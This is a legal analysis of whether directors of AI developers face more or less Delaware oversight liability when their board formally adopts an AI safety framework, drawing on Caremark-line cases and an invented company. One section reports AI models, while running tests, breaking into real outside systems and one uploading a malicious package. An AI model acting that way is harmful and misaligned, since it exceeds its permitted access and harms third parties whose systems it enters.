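# Does formal board adoption of an AI safety policy raise or lower directors' liability?

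## How directors become liable, and what it means for a board to adopt a safety policy

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks. A safety framework is an AI developer's written policy stating which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards, including those required before a model is released, and who decides. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework.

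A company's directors, who are elected by its stockholders, can leave an AI safety policy to the executives or adopt it themselves by a board vote, usually reserving later changes to the board or a committee. Adoption could affect the directors' chance of being sued, and in the worst case of paying damages themselves, if the company breaks or relaxes the policy and serious harm follows. A court might use the adopted policy as the standard for finding that the directors acted in bad faith, but the policy might also be their best evidence of good faith.

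The answer depends largely on Delaware law, which governs most large American corporations and applies to a Delaware company's directors even when someone sues them in another state.

### What directors owe, and who can sue them

Directors owe the company and its stockholders a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. Care means informing themselves and paying attention. Loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of their own and acting in good faith.

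Courts enforce the duty of care very lightly because of the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors decided on an informed basis, in good faith and in the company's interest. Unless a plaintiff overcomes that presumption, the court does not review the merits of the decision. The bluntest statement of the rule comes from Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. William Allen, then chief judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, wrote that a judge may think a board's decision "stupid" or even "egregious" and still have no ground for holding the directors liable, so long as they reached it by a rational process or in a good faith effort to advance the company's interests. The rule was meant to keep directors from being more cautious than their stockholders want. Investors can accept a good deal of risk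 in each company because they can spread their money over many, but directors would avoid risky projects if they had to pay for every choice that a later jury thought imprudent.

Exculpation also protects directors. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute lets a company include in its certificate of incorporation (its founding document, or charter) a clause freeing directors from damages for breaching the duty of care. The clause cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith. At a company with such a clause, even a grossly careless director owes no damages. To recover money from a director with no conflict of interest, a plaintiff has to prove bad faith, which is hard to do. According to Arcano, Parker and Majarian, in *What It Means for a Board To Exercise Oversight*, directors act in bad faith when they intend harm, consciously disregard their responsibilities, or fail to act when they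 know they have a duty to.

When bad management costs a company money, the legal claim belongs to the company, and the board decides whether to sue. Boards seldom sue their own members, but a stockholder can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company. The stockholder must first ask the board to sue or plead specific facts showing that the board could not judge that request impartially. Lawyers call this showing demand futility.

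A 2024 case against the directors of Walgreens Boots Alliance, the pharmacy chain, illustrates the test. According to Hogan Lovells (2024), the court looked for a majority of directors who had received a material benefit from the alleged misconduct, faced a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lacked independence from someone who had benefited, and did not find one. Although Walgreens had agreed to a $209.2 million settlement with the Department of Justice, the court dismissed the claims because it did not think the directors were substantially likely to be liable for failing in their oversight (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *2024 Caremark Developments*). The court weighs the directors' likely liability at the start, before the stockholder can compel anyone to testify, and many oversight cases end there.

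### Bad decisions and unconsidered inaction

The duty of oversight is named after the Caremark case. Caremark International was a health care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branch operations. Federal law forbade it to pay doctors for referring Medicare or Medicaid patients, but it paid doctors for consulting and research, and some of those doctors prescribed its products. After a four-year investigation and two indictments, the company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million to the government and private insurers. Stockholders sued the directors to recover that money. Allen only had to decide whether a proposed settlement was fair. He approved it, even though the directors would pay nothing, because the claims looked "extremely weak".

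Allen drew a distinction that matters for safety frameworks. A loss can follow from a board decision that was ill advised or negligent, or from an "unconsidered failure of the board to act" when proper attention might have prevented the loss. The business judgment rule protects the decision if the process behind it was sound, but it does not protect unconsidered inaction, because there is no judgment for a court to defer to.

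Courts therefore needed a separate test for inaction. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court had held, in a case about price-fixing at the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers, that directors without cause for suspicion need not run a "system of espionage" to catch wrongdoing. Allen read that holding narrowly. A board could assume that its employees were honest, but it still had to try in good faith to make sure the company had a reporting system that could bring directors timely information about legal compliance and business performance. The board could use its business judgment to decide how detailed the system should be. Directors would be liable only for "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a reasonable system. Caremark's directors were far from such a failure because they had internal audits, an ethics committee and lawyers' advice that the contracts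 were lawful.

Under this distinction, adopting a safety framework is a decision, and so is loosening it (amending it to make it less strict) or granting a waiver (a one-off exception approved by someone with authority). If the board takes these steps itself, on good information and in good faith, it starts with the protection of the business judgment rule.

A lapse is a departure from the framework that nobody authorized, such as a team shipping a model without running the required tests. The board has made no decision in this case. If the directors never learn of the lapse, a court will ask whether they tried to set up a way to learn of such lapses. If they do learn of it and let it pass, the court will ask whether they knowingly ignored it.

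The word "unconsidered" leaves room for directors to learn of a lapse, discuss it properly and conclude that the release should stand. They have then arguably made a decision, and can claim the protection that goes with one. That protection does not apply if the release would break positive law (binding statutes and regulations), because a board gets no deference for choosing to break the law.

### The two branches of oversight liability

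Allen was a trial judge reviewing a settlement. The Delaware Supreme Court first took up the oversight test ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006). The plaintiffs had sued fifteen present and former directors of AmSouth, a bank, without first making a demand on the board. AmSouth had agreed to pay $50 million in fines and penalties because employees failed to file the reports on suspicious transactions that federal law requires. A Treasury agency had concluded that the bank's anti-money-laundering program lacked adequate board oversight.

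The directors won all the same. Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* (2006) quotes the two situations in which oversight liability can arise:

- **No reporting system.** The directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls".
- **A system consciously ignored.** The directors set up a system but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations", and so kept themselves from learning about problems that needed their attention.

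On either branch, the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. This is harder than showing that they "should have known" of violations, which Allen listed in one passage of the *Caremark* opinion among the things a plaintiff might prove. After *Stone*, a director who should have realized that oversight was failing, but honestly did not, is not liable on either branch.

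Claims that directors consciously ignored an oversight system usually depend on red flags, which are warnings that reach directors and signal illegality or serious harm so clearly that ignoring them implies bad faith. Plenty of worrying news does not meet that standard. Arcano and colleagues describe a board that knew of rising consumer complaints and of a Federal Trade Commission investigation into them. The court found no red flag because neither the complaints nor the investigation established that the company had broken the law.

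In *Stone*, the Supreme Court also placed good faith inside the duty of loyalty, whereas Allen had treated oversight as part of the duty of care. Bad faith therefore leads to liability indirectly, as a breach of loyalty (Gibson Dunn, 2006). This classification has a large effect because exculpation covers breaches of the duty of care but not breaches of loyalty. An oversight claim is thus the main way directors who took nothing for themselves can still owe damages for a corporate disaster.

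According to Quimbee's *Stone v. Ritter*, a case summary for law students, the violations at AmSouth came from an employee who did not follow the bank's existing policies. A company, including an AI developer, can break its own rules and pay heavily for it without its directors having acted in bad faith.

When Arcano and colleagues wrote in 2022, no oversight claim of this kind had ever reached trial, but more had begun to survive motions to dismiss after decisions such as *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the 2019 case about an ice cream maker's listeria outbreak. A claim that survives exposes directors to costly discovery and gives them a reason to settle. Still, after the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight suit against Boeing's directors in August 2026, Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) concluded in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that pleading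 bad faith remains difficult even after events that make headlines.

### AI cases so far

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported in May that no Delaware court had adjudicated an AI oversight claim, and *Operational AI Washing* (Coleman, King and Janvier, 2026) found no final decision in June. Coleman and colleagues expect the courts to apply existing principles unchanged. This forecast is sensible, but it comes from lawyers who advise companies, and it leaves open what those principles imply for a policy that a company wrote for itself.

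Shareholders have filed several derivative suits over training data. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on directors' liability and insurance, reports one filed against Adobe's board in April 2026 and another filed on June 30 against 14 directors and officers of Microsoft. The plaintiffs allege that the directors knowingly let their companies infringe copyright to build AI products. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* describes a similar complaint in California federal court.

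The newest suit is against Alphabet, Google's parent. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* that stockholder Phil Rosen sued 13 directors and executives, including the chief executive and both founders, in federal court in San Jose on November 11, 2026. Rosen alleges that they let Google train its AI on pirated books, scraped images, copied music and recorded voices while describing the work to investors as "responsible AI". He accuses them of breaching their duties to the company, profiting unjustly at its expense and breaking federal law on proxy statements, which are the documents that stockholders read before they vote. He wants damages, the return of executives' pay, and a court order changing how the board oversees compliance with copyright and biometric privacy law.

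Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a complaint that the board had warnings and ignored them. Alphabet is a Delaware corporation, so a California judge should apply Delaware's fiduciary law. At the end of November, no court had tested any of the allegations, and Alphabet had not yet responded. The alleged red flags concern violations of copyright and biometric privacy law, whereas a suit based on a safety framework would have to argue from the company's own policy, at least where no statute backs it. As reported, neither the Alphabet complaint nor the other three makes that argument.

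### What a safety framework contains

The core of a framework is matching capabilities to safeguards. The July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists these pairs in a table. One threshold is a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic plans to maintain filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass them, continual testing for ways around them, and security measures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, sorts risks into tiers. If the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures reduce that risk.

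A framework also specifies who decides. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

AI safety policies change often, and sometimes they become less strict. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic says it loosened this commitment because if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set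 the pace. It issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its own framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), after one unreleased model breached another company's systems and a different model, Astra, came close to or crossed a critical threshold for hacking ability. A board that adopts a framework should therefore expect to vote on it again, possibly within months and under commercial pressure.

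### Forms of ownership, and who can amend

"The board adopted the policy" can describe several arrangements, and they differ most in who can change the policy afterwards.

| Form | What the board does | Who can amend the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Management policy | Nothing formal | Executives, whenever they like |
| Policy the board has noted | Receives it, and the minutes record this | Executives, though the board may ask them for notice |
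| Board resolution | Votes to adopt it as the board's own act | The board, or whoever the resolution empowers |
| Committee charter | Gives a standing committee written responsibility for it | Whoever the committee's charter names; the board can rewrite that charter |
| Bylaw | Writes the rule into the company's standing internal rules | Stockholders, and also directors if the certificate of incorporation gives them the power |
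| Certificate of incorporation | Proposes the provision to stockholders | Board and stockholders together |

Real companies mix these arrangements. Caremark's managers issued a guide on contracts with doctors, which lawyers reviewed most years, and a board committee adopted an internal audit charter in 1993. The settlement then required the full board to pass resolutions and create a compliance committee. Under OpenAI's 2025 arrangement, executives decide on safeguards and a board committee monitors those decisions.

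A board resolution constrains executives much more than directors. Officers cannot lawfully override an act of the board, so after adoption they can no longer loosen the policy quietly. The board can still repeal the policy by an ordinary majority, even a month later, but any loosening now requires a board decision, with a vote and minutes. When executives loosen a policy that is under their own control, the directors have usually decided nothing, so a stockholder who later blames the directors has to challenge their oversight.

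Coleman and colleagues advise boards to assign AI oversight in a committee's charter, not only in the minutes, because the assignment then outlasts changes in the committee's membership and is visible to any stockholder who inspects the company's governance documents. This makes the committee responsible for oversight, but it can leave management in control of the safety framework unless the charter gives that control to the committee.

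Bylaws and certificate provisions are much harder to undo. Under Delaware's statute, stockholders always keep the power to amend bylaws, even where directors share it, and changing the certificate generally takes a board resolution followed by a stockholder vote. A safety rule placed in either document would be difficult to drop under pressure, but also difficult to correct. Had Anthropic's policy been in its certificate, the five versions of 2026 would have required five rounds of stockholder approval. A more workable provision would set the procedure, for instance that only the full board may grant a waiver, and leave the thresholds in a document that the board can revise.

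### An invented developer

No court has ruled on a board's adoption of an AI safety policy, so this section uses an invented company, Wexcombe, as an example. Wexcombe is a privately held, for-profit Delaware corporation. Its seven directors are the chief executive, a co-founder who runs research, two partners from venture funds that own Wexcombe stock, and three outsiders with no other tie to the company. The company's certificate of incorporation has an exculpation clause.

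Wexcombe's executives wrote and published its safety framework. The central rule bars the release of any model that can significantly help a person with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, until the company reaches Security Level 3. At that level, Wexcombe's defenses would stop an organized criminal group from stealing the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who had them could run the model without safeguards. The head of safety tests whether each new model can give such help and reports the result to the chief executive, who decides whether to release it. The directors have seen the framework once, in a slide presentation.

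A resolution now before the directors would adopt the framework as the board's own policy and allow only the full board to amend or waive it. It would also require the head of safety to report to the directors each quarter, and immediately if a model crosses the threshold. Wexcombe's next model is still in training, and the company has not yet reached Security Level 3.

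## The view that adoption raises liability

Stockholders who want damages from directors usually have to prove bad faith, which is a state of mind. Shapira (2025), in *Conceptualizing Caremark*, points out that directors rarely condone lawbreaking openly or admit that they never tried to oversee a risk. Judges therefore infer what directors were thinking from their actions and the papers in front of them. Shapira quotes a Delaware judge in a 2023 case about Walmart: "Sophisticated and well-advised individuals do not formally document bad faith decisions."

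The case against adopting a safety framework is that directors create records that come close to documenting their own bad faith. They set a written limit, order management to report any breach to them, and keep the reports.

### From the vote to the lawsuit

If Wexcombe's directors pass the resolution, a future plaintiff will have a standard against which to measure their conduct. Without it, a stockholder who called a release reckless would have to persuade a judge that a particular level of security was plainly necessary, and the directors could reply that reasonable people disagree. After the vote, the directors will have declared that a model with this ability is too dangerous to release below Security Level 3. They would struggle to claim later that they did not understand the danger or thought it was a technical detail.

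The reporting duty then helps the plaintiff show who knew what. Under the old arrangement, the head of safety told the chief executive the test results, and the co-founder who runs research would probably have heard them too, making two directors out of seven. A stockholder who sues without first asking the board to bring the claim has to disqualify a majority of directors, which at Wexcombe means four. Under the resolution, all seven receive the report, and the company keeps a copy.

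Wexcombe then finishes training its next model. Tests show that the model crosses the framework's biological weapons threshold, and Wexcombe is still short of Level 3. A competitor has just launched a similar model, so the chief executive releases Wexcombe's without asking the board. That same day, the head of safety tells the directors that the model is over the threshold, the security is inadequate and nobody has granted a waiver.

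The adopted threshold matters most here. Shapira explains that directors constantly receive reports of possible risks and need not act on each one. Courts look for warnings of a clear and present risk, closely tied to the harm that followed. A memo saying that some testers feel uneasy about the model's grasp of biology would probably not qualify. But the same test results show a breach when they are measured against a threshold that the directors voted for.

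The directors do nothing about the report. The minutes of their next meeting show that they received it and moved on to the budget. Nobody proposes a waiver, asks the chief executive to withdraw the model, or asks when Level 3 will be ready. Five months later a criminal group steals the weights, and Wexcombe loses its largest customers and pays a large settlement.

The stockholders' complaint can now give the date of the vote, the date of the report, the names of everyone who received it and the text of the minutes. The directors cannot say that they thought somebody else was dealing with the problem, because they had reserved waivers to themselves. "Conscious disregard" would be a fair description of what they did. Even causation, often a difficulty in these suits, looks manageable, since the framework defines Level 3 as security that would stop an organized criminal group. (If a government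 had stolen the weights, the directors could argue that Level 3 would have made no difference.)

The complaint's weak point is that Wexcombe has so far broken only its own rule, whereas most successful oversight cases involve violations of the law.

The law firm KJK, advising companies on policies for using AI tools, warns that adopting a template unedited creates "a written record of controls you are not following", which opponents can obtain in a lawsuit. This advice is about templates and does not address directors' personal liability, but the Wexcombe plaintiffs would be using such a record.

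Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a post about AI systems that rewrite their own code or training procedures, argues that a governance failure does not by itself show bad faith. The position changes if directors were warned about the particular danger and went ahead without insisting on proper reports. For executives, the post's example of a red flag is an internal report that safety metrics "have drifted outside documented tolerances", if nobody passes it on to the board. A safety framework is largely a list of documented tolerances, and Wexcombe's resolution requires any departure from the most important one to be reported directly to the directors.

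### The Clovis case

A lawsuit over a cancer drug followed much the same course. Clovis Oncology was a young company with no products on the market. Its prospects rested largely on rociletinib, a lung cancer drug aimed at a market worth an estimated $3 billion a year, and it was racing AstraZeneca, which was developing a rival drug, Tagrisso. When stockholders sued, the directors asked the Court of Chancery to dismiss the case, so Slights (2019), in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, had to take the facts as the stockholders alleged them.

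Before a clinical trial starts, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the company to agree to a protocol, a set of standards for running the trial and measuring success. Clovis built its protocol on RECIST, a widely used set of criteria for judging whether a tumor has responded to treatment. It could have chosen other criteria, but regulators preferred RECIST, and investors could use it to compare rociletinib with competing drugs. The central measure was the objective response rate, the percentage of patients whose tumors shrink meaningfully. According to the stockholders, a response counted under RECIST only after a later scan confirmed it.

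Clovis's managers were counting unconfirmed responses as well, and the board's own papers showed it:

- **June 2014.** The directors reviewed a response rate of 58 percent. Management told them that it would improve "as patients get to their second and third scans", so some of the responses still lacked confirmation.
- **Later in 2014.** One presentation set rociletinib's mixed rate of 63 percent against a confirmed 70 percent for Tagrisso. Another labeled rociletinib's rate "Unconfirmed".
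- **December 2014.** A report warned that by mid-March the rate would be below 60 percent and could be below 50.
- **April 2015.** Slides showed that no subgroup of patients had a rate above 53.3 percent.
- **October 2015.** A slide gave rociletinib's rate as 46 percent, marked as a mixture of confirmed and unconfirmed responses, again beside a confirmed rate for Tagrisso.

Meanwhile the company kept telling the public that the rate was around 60 percent. The directors signed an annual report that repeated the inflated numbers. In July 2015 the whole board signed a prospectus that also gave the rate as 60 percent, and the share offering raised more than $316 million.

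That November the FDA insisted on confirmed responses, and Clovis announced that the confirmed rate was as low as 28 to 34 percent. Its share price fell 70 percent, wiping out more than $1 billion of market value. Clovis withdrew its application for approval the following May. It later agreed to a $20 million civil penalty in a Securities and Exchange Commission case and settled one investor class action for $142 million in cash and stock.

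The stockholders argued both branches of the oversight test. They failed on the first because Clovis clearly had a reporting system. A board committee was responsible for overseeing compliance with FDA requirements, and the directors reviewed detailed information about the trial at every meeting. The quality of that reporting counted against the directors on the second branch, because it meant they had been repeatedly informed of the problem.

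Slights held that the complaint supported an inference that the directors knew the protocol incorporated RECIST, which required confirmed responses, as did industry practice and FDA guidance. It also supported an inference that they knew management was publishing unconfirmed responses and did nothing about it. He noted that the board was full of experts, among them a Harvard professor who had led many early trials of cancer treatments, and that the labels on the slides should at least have prompted questions. Seyarto Flores notes in *Defining a "Good Faith" Director* that the court also inferred knowledge from the board's own use of the faulty data.

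Three of the Clovis directors had sold some stock before the bad news came out, but Slights dismissed the insider trading claim because each had kept at least 96 percent of their holdings. Slights still found a substantial likelihood that the directors would be liable, even though they had spent hours of their meetings on the drug.

Slights did not find the directors liable. They disputed the stockholders' reading of RECIST and argued that the FDA had accepted unconfirmed responses as interim results. Slights warned that causation would be hard to prove, since rociletinib may not have worked whatever the board did.

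Plaintiffs still gain a great deal by surviving a motion to dismiss. In July 2025 an $8 billion claim against directors and officers of Meta went to trial, perhaps the first oversight claim involving a public company's director to get that far, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The parties settled on the second day. Courts still dismiss many such suits, as one did in the Boeing ruling of August 2026.

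### How much of the result came from drug law

A clinical trial protocol resembles a safety framework in that the company chooses the standard, uses it to reassure outsiders, and measures a product against it under competitive pressure. But Clovis's protocol had legal force that a company's own policy may lack. By Slights's account, the FDA will not approve a drug if the company departs from the protocol, and Clovis had violated FDA regulations as well as its own rules. Clovis was also misleading investors, which is unlawful regardless of the protocol.

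Slights relied heavily on this. He observed that Delaware courts are more inclined to find directors liable for failing to oversee compliance with positive law than for failing to oversee ordinary business risk. In his view, boards must exercise oversight more rigorously when "externally imposed regulations" govern the company's most critical operations.

Most of the lawyers who wrote about the decision emphasized the role of external regulation. Zeberkiewicz and Greco, whose law firm had defended eight of the directors, made it central to their reading in *In re Clovis* (2019). Gardner Davis and Neda Sharifi of Foley & Lardner, writing for Bloomberg Law, concluded that directors' personal risk rises substantially when comprehensive laws govern critical operations. A looser reading is possible, since the headline summary in Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Court Again Finds Bad Faith Adequately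 Pled Against Directors* (2019) describes trial data that "flouted governing industry protocols" and does not mention regulation. If industry protocols are enough to support a claim against directors, an AI safety framework might be too.

The opinion fits the narrower reading better. When Slights mentioned that Clovis had been free to choose other criteria, he was explaining why the directors must have known that RECIST applied. The voluntary choice helped prove knowledge, but ignoring a breach was serious largely because of the regulation behind the protocol. *Clovis* is thus good authority that reports measured against a known standard can prove what directors knew, but much weaker authority that ignoring a purely private standard is bad faith.

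How much this helps an AI company's directors depends partly on statute. The law already requires some safety frameworks. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish one for catastrophic risks.

### Reports that AI boards can now expect

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had entered other organizations' computer systems. Besides the breach that occurred before OpenAI rewrote its framework, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to *Australia Plots AI Crackdown After OpenAI's Medicare Breach* (Information Age, 2026).

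*An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one case a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

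Reports like these are more likely to count as red flags than Wexcombe's breach, because breaking into a computer system can be a crime. It is less clear whether the company has committed one, since American computer crime law generally requires intentional access and nobody at Anthropic meant the tests to reach real targets. A first incident may also surprise a careful board. Directors face more risk from a second incident if it has the same cause and they did nothing after the first. The public disclosures do not suggest that either board ignored what it learned, and both companies visibly responded.

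Without an adopted framework, directors who receive such a report learn that something alarming happened and have to judge how alarming it was. If they have adopted a framework that sets a threshold for hacking ability and requires particular safeguards above it, they may also learn from the report that the company has broken a rule they made. Real thresholds are often less clear than Wexcombe's, though. Axios reported that OpenAI's Astra model had come close to or crossed a critical threshold, and directors who receive such an ambiguous finding can plausibly say that they saw a hard question and no clear violation.

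### Why a director might prefer not to know

If reports expose directors to liability, directors have a reason to want fewer of them. Jennifer Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) analyzes a version of this problem for companies. Monitoring employees deters some wrongdoing, which lowers a company's expected penalties, but it also makes the remaining wrongdoing easier for the government to detect and punish, which raises them. If the second effect is larger, a company that is liable for everything its employees do is better off not monitoring them.

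In a numerical example from Arlen and Kraakman's *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), the company's expected cost is the number of wrongs, times the chance that the government detects each one, times the penalty *F*, plus the cost of monitoring *M* if the company monitors. Monitoring reduces the number of employees who break the law from five to three, but raises the chance of detection from one in five to one in two.

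- Without monitoring: 5 × 1/5 × *F* = *F*
- With monitoring: 3 × 1/2 × *F* + *M* = 1.5*F* + *M*

Monitoring prevents two of the five wrongs, but a company that monitors pays at least 50% more than one that doesn't. Raising the penalty, *F*, widens the gap because the monitoring company pays a larger multiple of *F*.

The result depends on the numbers. In a variant that Arlen and Kraakman also consider, monitoring leaves only two wrongs, each with a one-in-three chance of detection. The expected penalty then falls to two-thirds of *F*, so monitoring is worthwhile if it costs less than a third of *F*.

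To solve this particular problem, they propose making liability depend on whether the company did its duty. A company that monitors properly would then owe no penalty, and its only cost would be *M*. If the penalty for failing to monitor is 2*M*, a company in the first example that does not monitor expects to pay 2*M*, so monitoring is cheaper.

Directors are already in something like this second position. They are liable only for violations they handle in bad faith, and the company pays for monitoring. A director who receives a report and deals with it honestly should owe nothing, however many violations come to light. Taken alone, that suggests the perverse effect should disappear for directors.

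Directors can have a reason to avoid learning about misconduct because their duty to act depends on what they know. Arlen (2023) argues in *Evolution of Director Oversight Duties and Liability under Caremark* that directors who learn of lawbreaking must end it, so those who want the profits from it do best when they avoid finding out. Arlen adds that a duty to be informed about detected misconduct could backfire unless directors also had a duty to try to detect it, because they might respond by having the company stop looking.

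Suppose, adapting the first example's numbers, that without adoption Wexcombe would breach its framework five times over some years, and its directors would hear about one of those breaches. With adoption, there would be three breaches, and the directors would hear about all of them. The company would be safer, but the directors would have three occasions to ignore a warning instead of one. If they were as likely as before to ignore any given report, their exposure would triple. It would stay the same only if they became a third as likely to do so, and they would have no exposure of this kind if they acted on every report.

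The view that adoption raises liability is therefore most persuasive for a board that expects to be inattentive or to depart from the policy when a competitor launches first. Even that board would not be safe remaining ignorant, because directors who make no attempt to learn about a central risk can be liable under the first branch of the oversight test. Shapira finds that courts have become more willing to fault directors for what they did not know.

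Arlen would go further for companies that make public claims about security. The D&O Diary's *Cybersecurity and the Duty of Oversight* (2025) reports Arlen's argument about SolarWinds, the software company whose products hackers used to reach thousands of its customers. Arlen argues that plaintiffs could establish liability by showing that the directors had neither required management to report whether the company's public statements were materially misleading nor sought the company's own audit of its systems. A published safety framework is also a public statement, so the same reasoning could reach directors who had never voted on one. But the Delaware courts dismissed the suit against SolarWinds' directors for failing to plead bad faith, so for now ignorance still gives some protection to a board that leaves its framework to management.

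Arlen's account of directors concerns crimes, which a board has no power to permit. When Wexcombe's directors learned that the chief executive had broken the framework, they could have ordered the model withdrawn, or examined the risk and voted on a waiver. The plaintiffs' case depends on the directors having done neither.

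## The view that adoption lowers liability

Wexcombe's directors could try to avoid that lawsuit by voting the resolution down. Most of them would then learn of a dangerous test result only if somebody chose to mention it. On the view that adoption lowers liability, rejecting the resolution is the riskier choice. A board with no means of hearing about its company's gravest danger may fail the first branch of the oversight test, which requires directors to try to set up a reporting system.

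### Blue Bell's sanitation manual

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, makes ice cream and little else. In early 2015 its products were contaminated with listeria bacteria, and three people died. Blue Bell recalled all its products, shut down production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workers. Short of cash, it took an investment that diluted its existing stockholders, one of whom sued the directors. The case, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, reached the Delaware Supreme Court, where Chief Justice Strine (2019) took the facts from the complaint and from board minutes the stockholder had obtained.

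Managers had years of warnings. Federal and state inspectors repeatedly faulted the plants from 2009 on, once for condensation dripping into empty ice cream cartons. Tests found listeria five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. None of those results appear in the minutes of the board's 2014 meetings, where the only reference to sanitation is a manager's remark in September that a recent outside audit "went well". On February 13, 2015, Blue Bell learned that Texas health officials had found listeria in its samples. The directors met six days later, four days before the first recall began, and did not discuss the finding.

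The directors replied that Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, written procedures for consumer complaints, outside audits and regular government inspections, and that managers briefed the board on operations. The trial judge accepted this and dismissed the case, reasoning that the stockholder was really objecting to how well the controls had worked. (The judge was Slights, who decided *Clovis* a year later.)

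The Supreme Court reversed. Strine reasoned that the manual and the inspections showed only what managers were doing, and that the board needed some system of its own. The directors had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety, and no rule requiring managers to bring them safety reports.

Strine wrote that boards have wide discretion over the design of such a system but must try to build one for the company's central compliance risks. He called food safety "mission critical" at Blue Bell, which could not thrive unless customers trusted its one product. Lawyers and judges now use the phrase for risks so central to a business that a board cannot credibly leave them off its agenda. Keeping dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands is plausibly mission critical for a company that sells only AI models. But food safety was also a legal obligation, and a court might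 ask less of a board where no statute addresses the danger.

Wexcombe's present arrangement looks much like Blue Bell's. Management has a written policy, someone runs the tests, and the directors have seen one slide presentation. After a disaster, the directors would offer much the same defense that failed in *Marchand*.

In July 2020, the Court of Chancery approved a settlement of more than $60 million in the Blue Bell case (Montgomery, 2020, *$60M Blue Bell Listeria Settlement Gets Chancery Court Nod*). According to H2O's casebook note *Marchand v. Barnhill (Del. 2019)*, Delaware courts had long dismissed every oversight claim before this one. That exaggerates slightly, but after *Marchand* a board with no oversight system had good reason to worry.

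Strine also explained why directors usually win. In most of the cases that courts had dismissed, the plaintiffs had to concede that the board had a relevant committee, a regular protocol for reports, or outside monitors. One example was AmSouth, the bank in *Stone v. Ritter*. An outside auditor's report showed that its board had "received and approved relevant policies and procedures", delegated the compliance work and relied on periodic reports. Strine came close to saying that adopting a policy is evidence of good faith, though approval was one item among several and it is hard to know how much it would have counted alone.

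In *Marchand*, a board resolution did not help the directors. In March 2015, two days after Blue Bell had to recall more products, the board adopted a resolution that expressed support for the chief executive and encouraged employees to make wholesome ice cream, but didn't require anyone to report anything. A resolution that only endorses the safety framework would probably do little to protect Wexcombe's directors.

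### Boeing's two lawsuits

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and stockholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety. In September 2021 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the case. As the law firm Debevoise recounts in *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), the court found that no board committee oversaw aircraft safety and that the directors received no regular reports about it. Under a settlement that November, Boeing received $237.5 million and had to reform its board.

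The settlement created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors and an internal safety organization that reported to the committee. At least three directors had to know about aviation, engineering or product safety. Boeing also had to separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair.

*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) describes how the board's system for overseeing safety worked in practice. The board discussed safety at every meeting, and the new committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The committee received a register of manufacturing risks with plans for reducing each one, reports on in-service incidents and their likely causes, and updates on the channel for employees to raise concerns. The incident reports were meant to inform directors of serious events within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. A separate audit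 committee received a yearly report on compliance risks.

On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries, and the plane landed safely. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair some rivets, and nobody had put the bolts back. No one on the job that day had experience with door plugs. The workers kept no record of the removal, and nobody inspected the plug before the plane left the factory.

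The safety committee met within a day and twice more the following week. However, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed 97 alleged instances of noncompliance by Boeing, and the Department of Justice concluded that the company had broken the agreement that had spared it prosecution over the crashes.

Stockholders obtained the board's records and sued again. This time they could not plausibly claim that Boeing had no reporting system, so they argued that the system had produced "dozens" of red flags and that the directors had ignored them. They devoted 95 pages of their complaint to three years of reports, presentations and updates. On August 13, 2026, Zurn, who had also decided the first case, dismissed the second.

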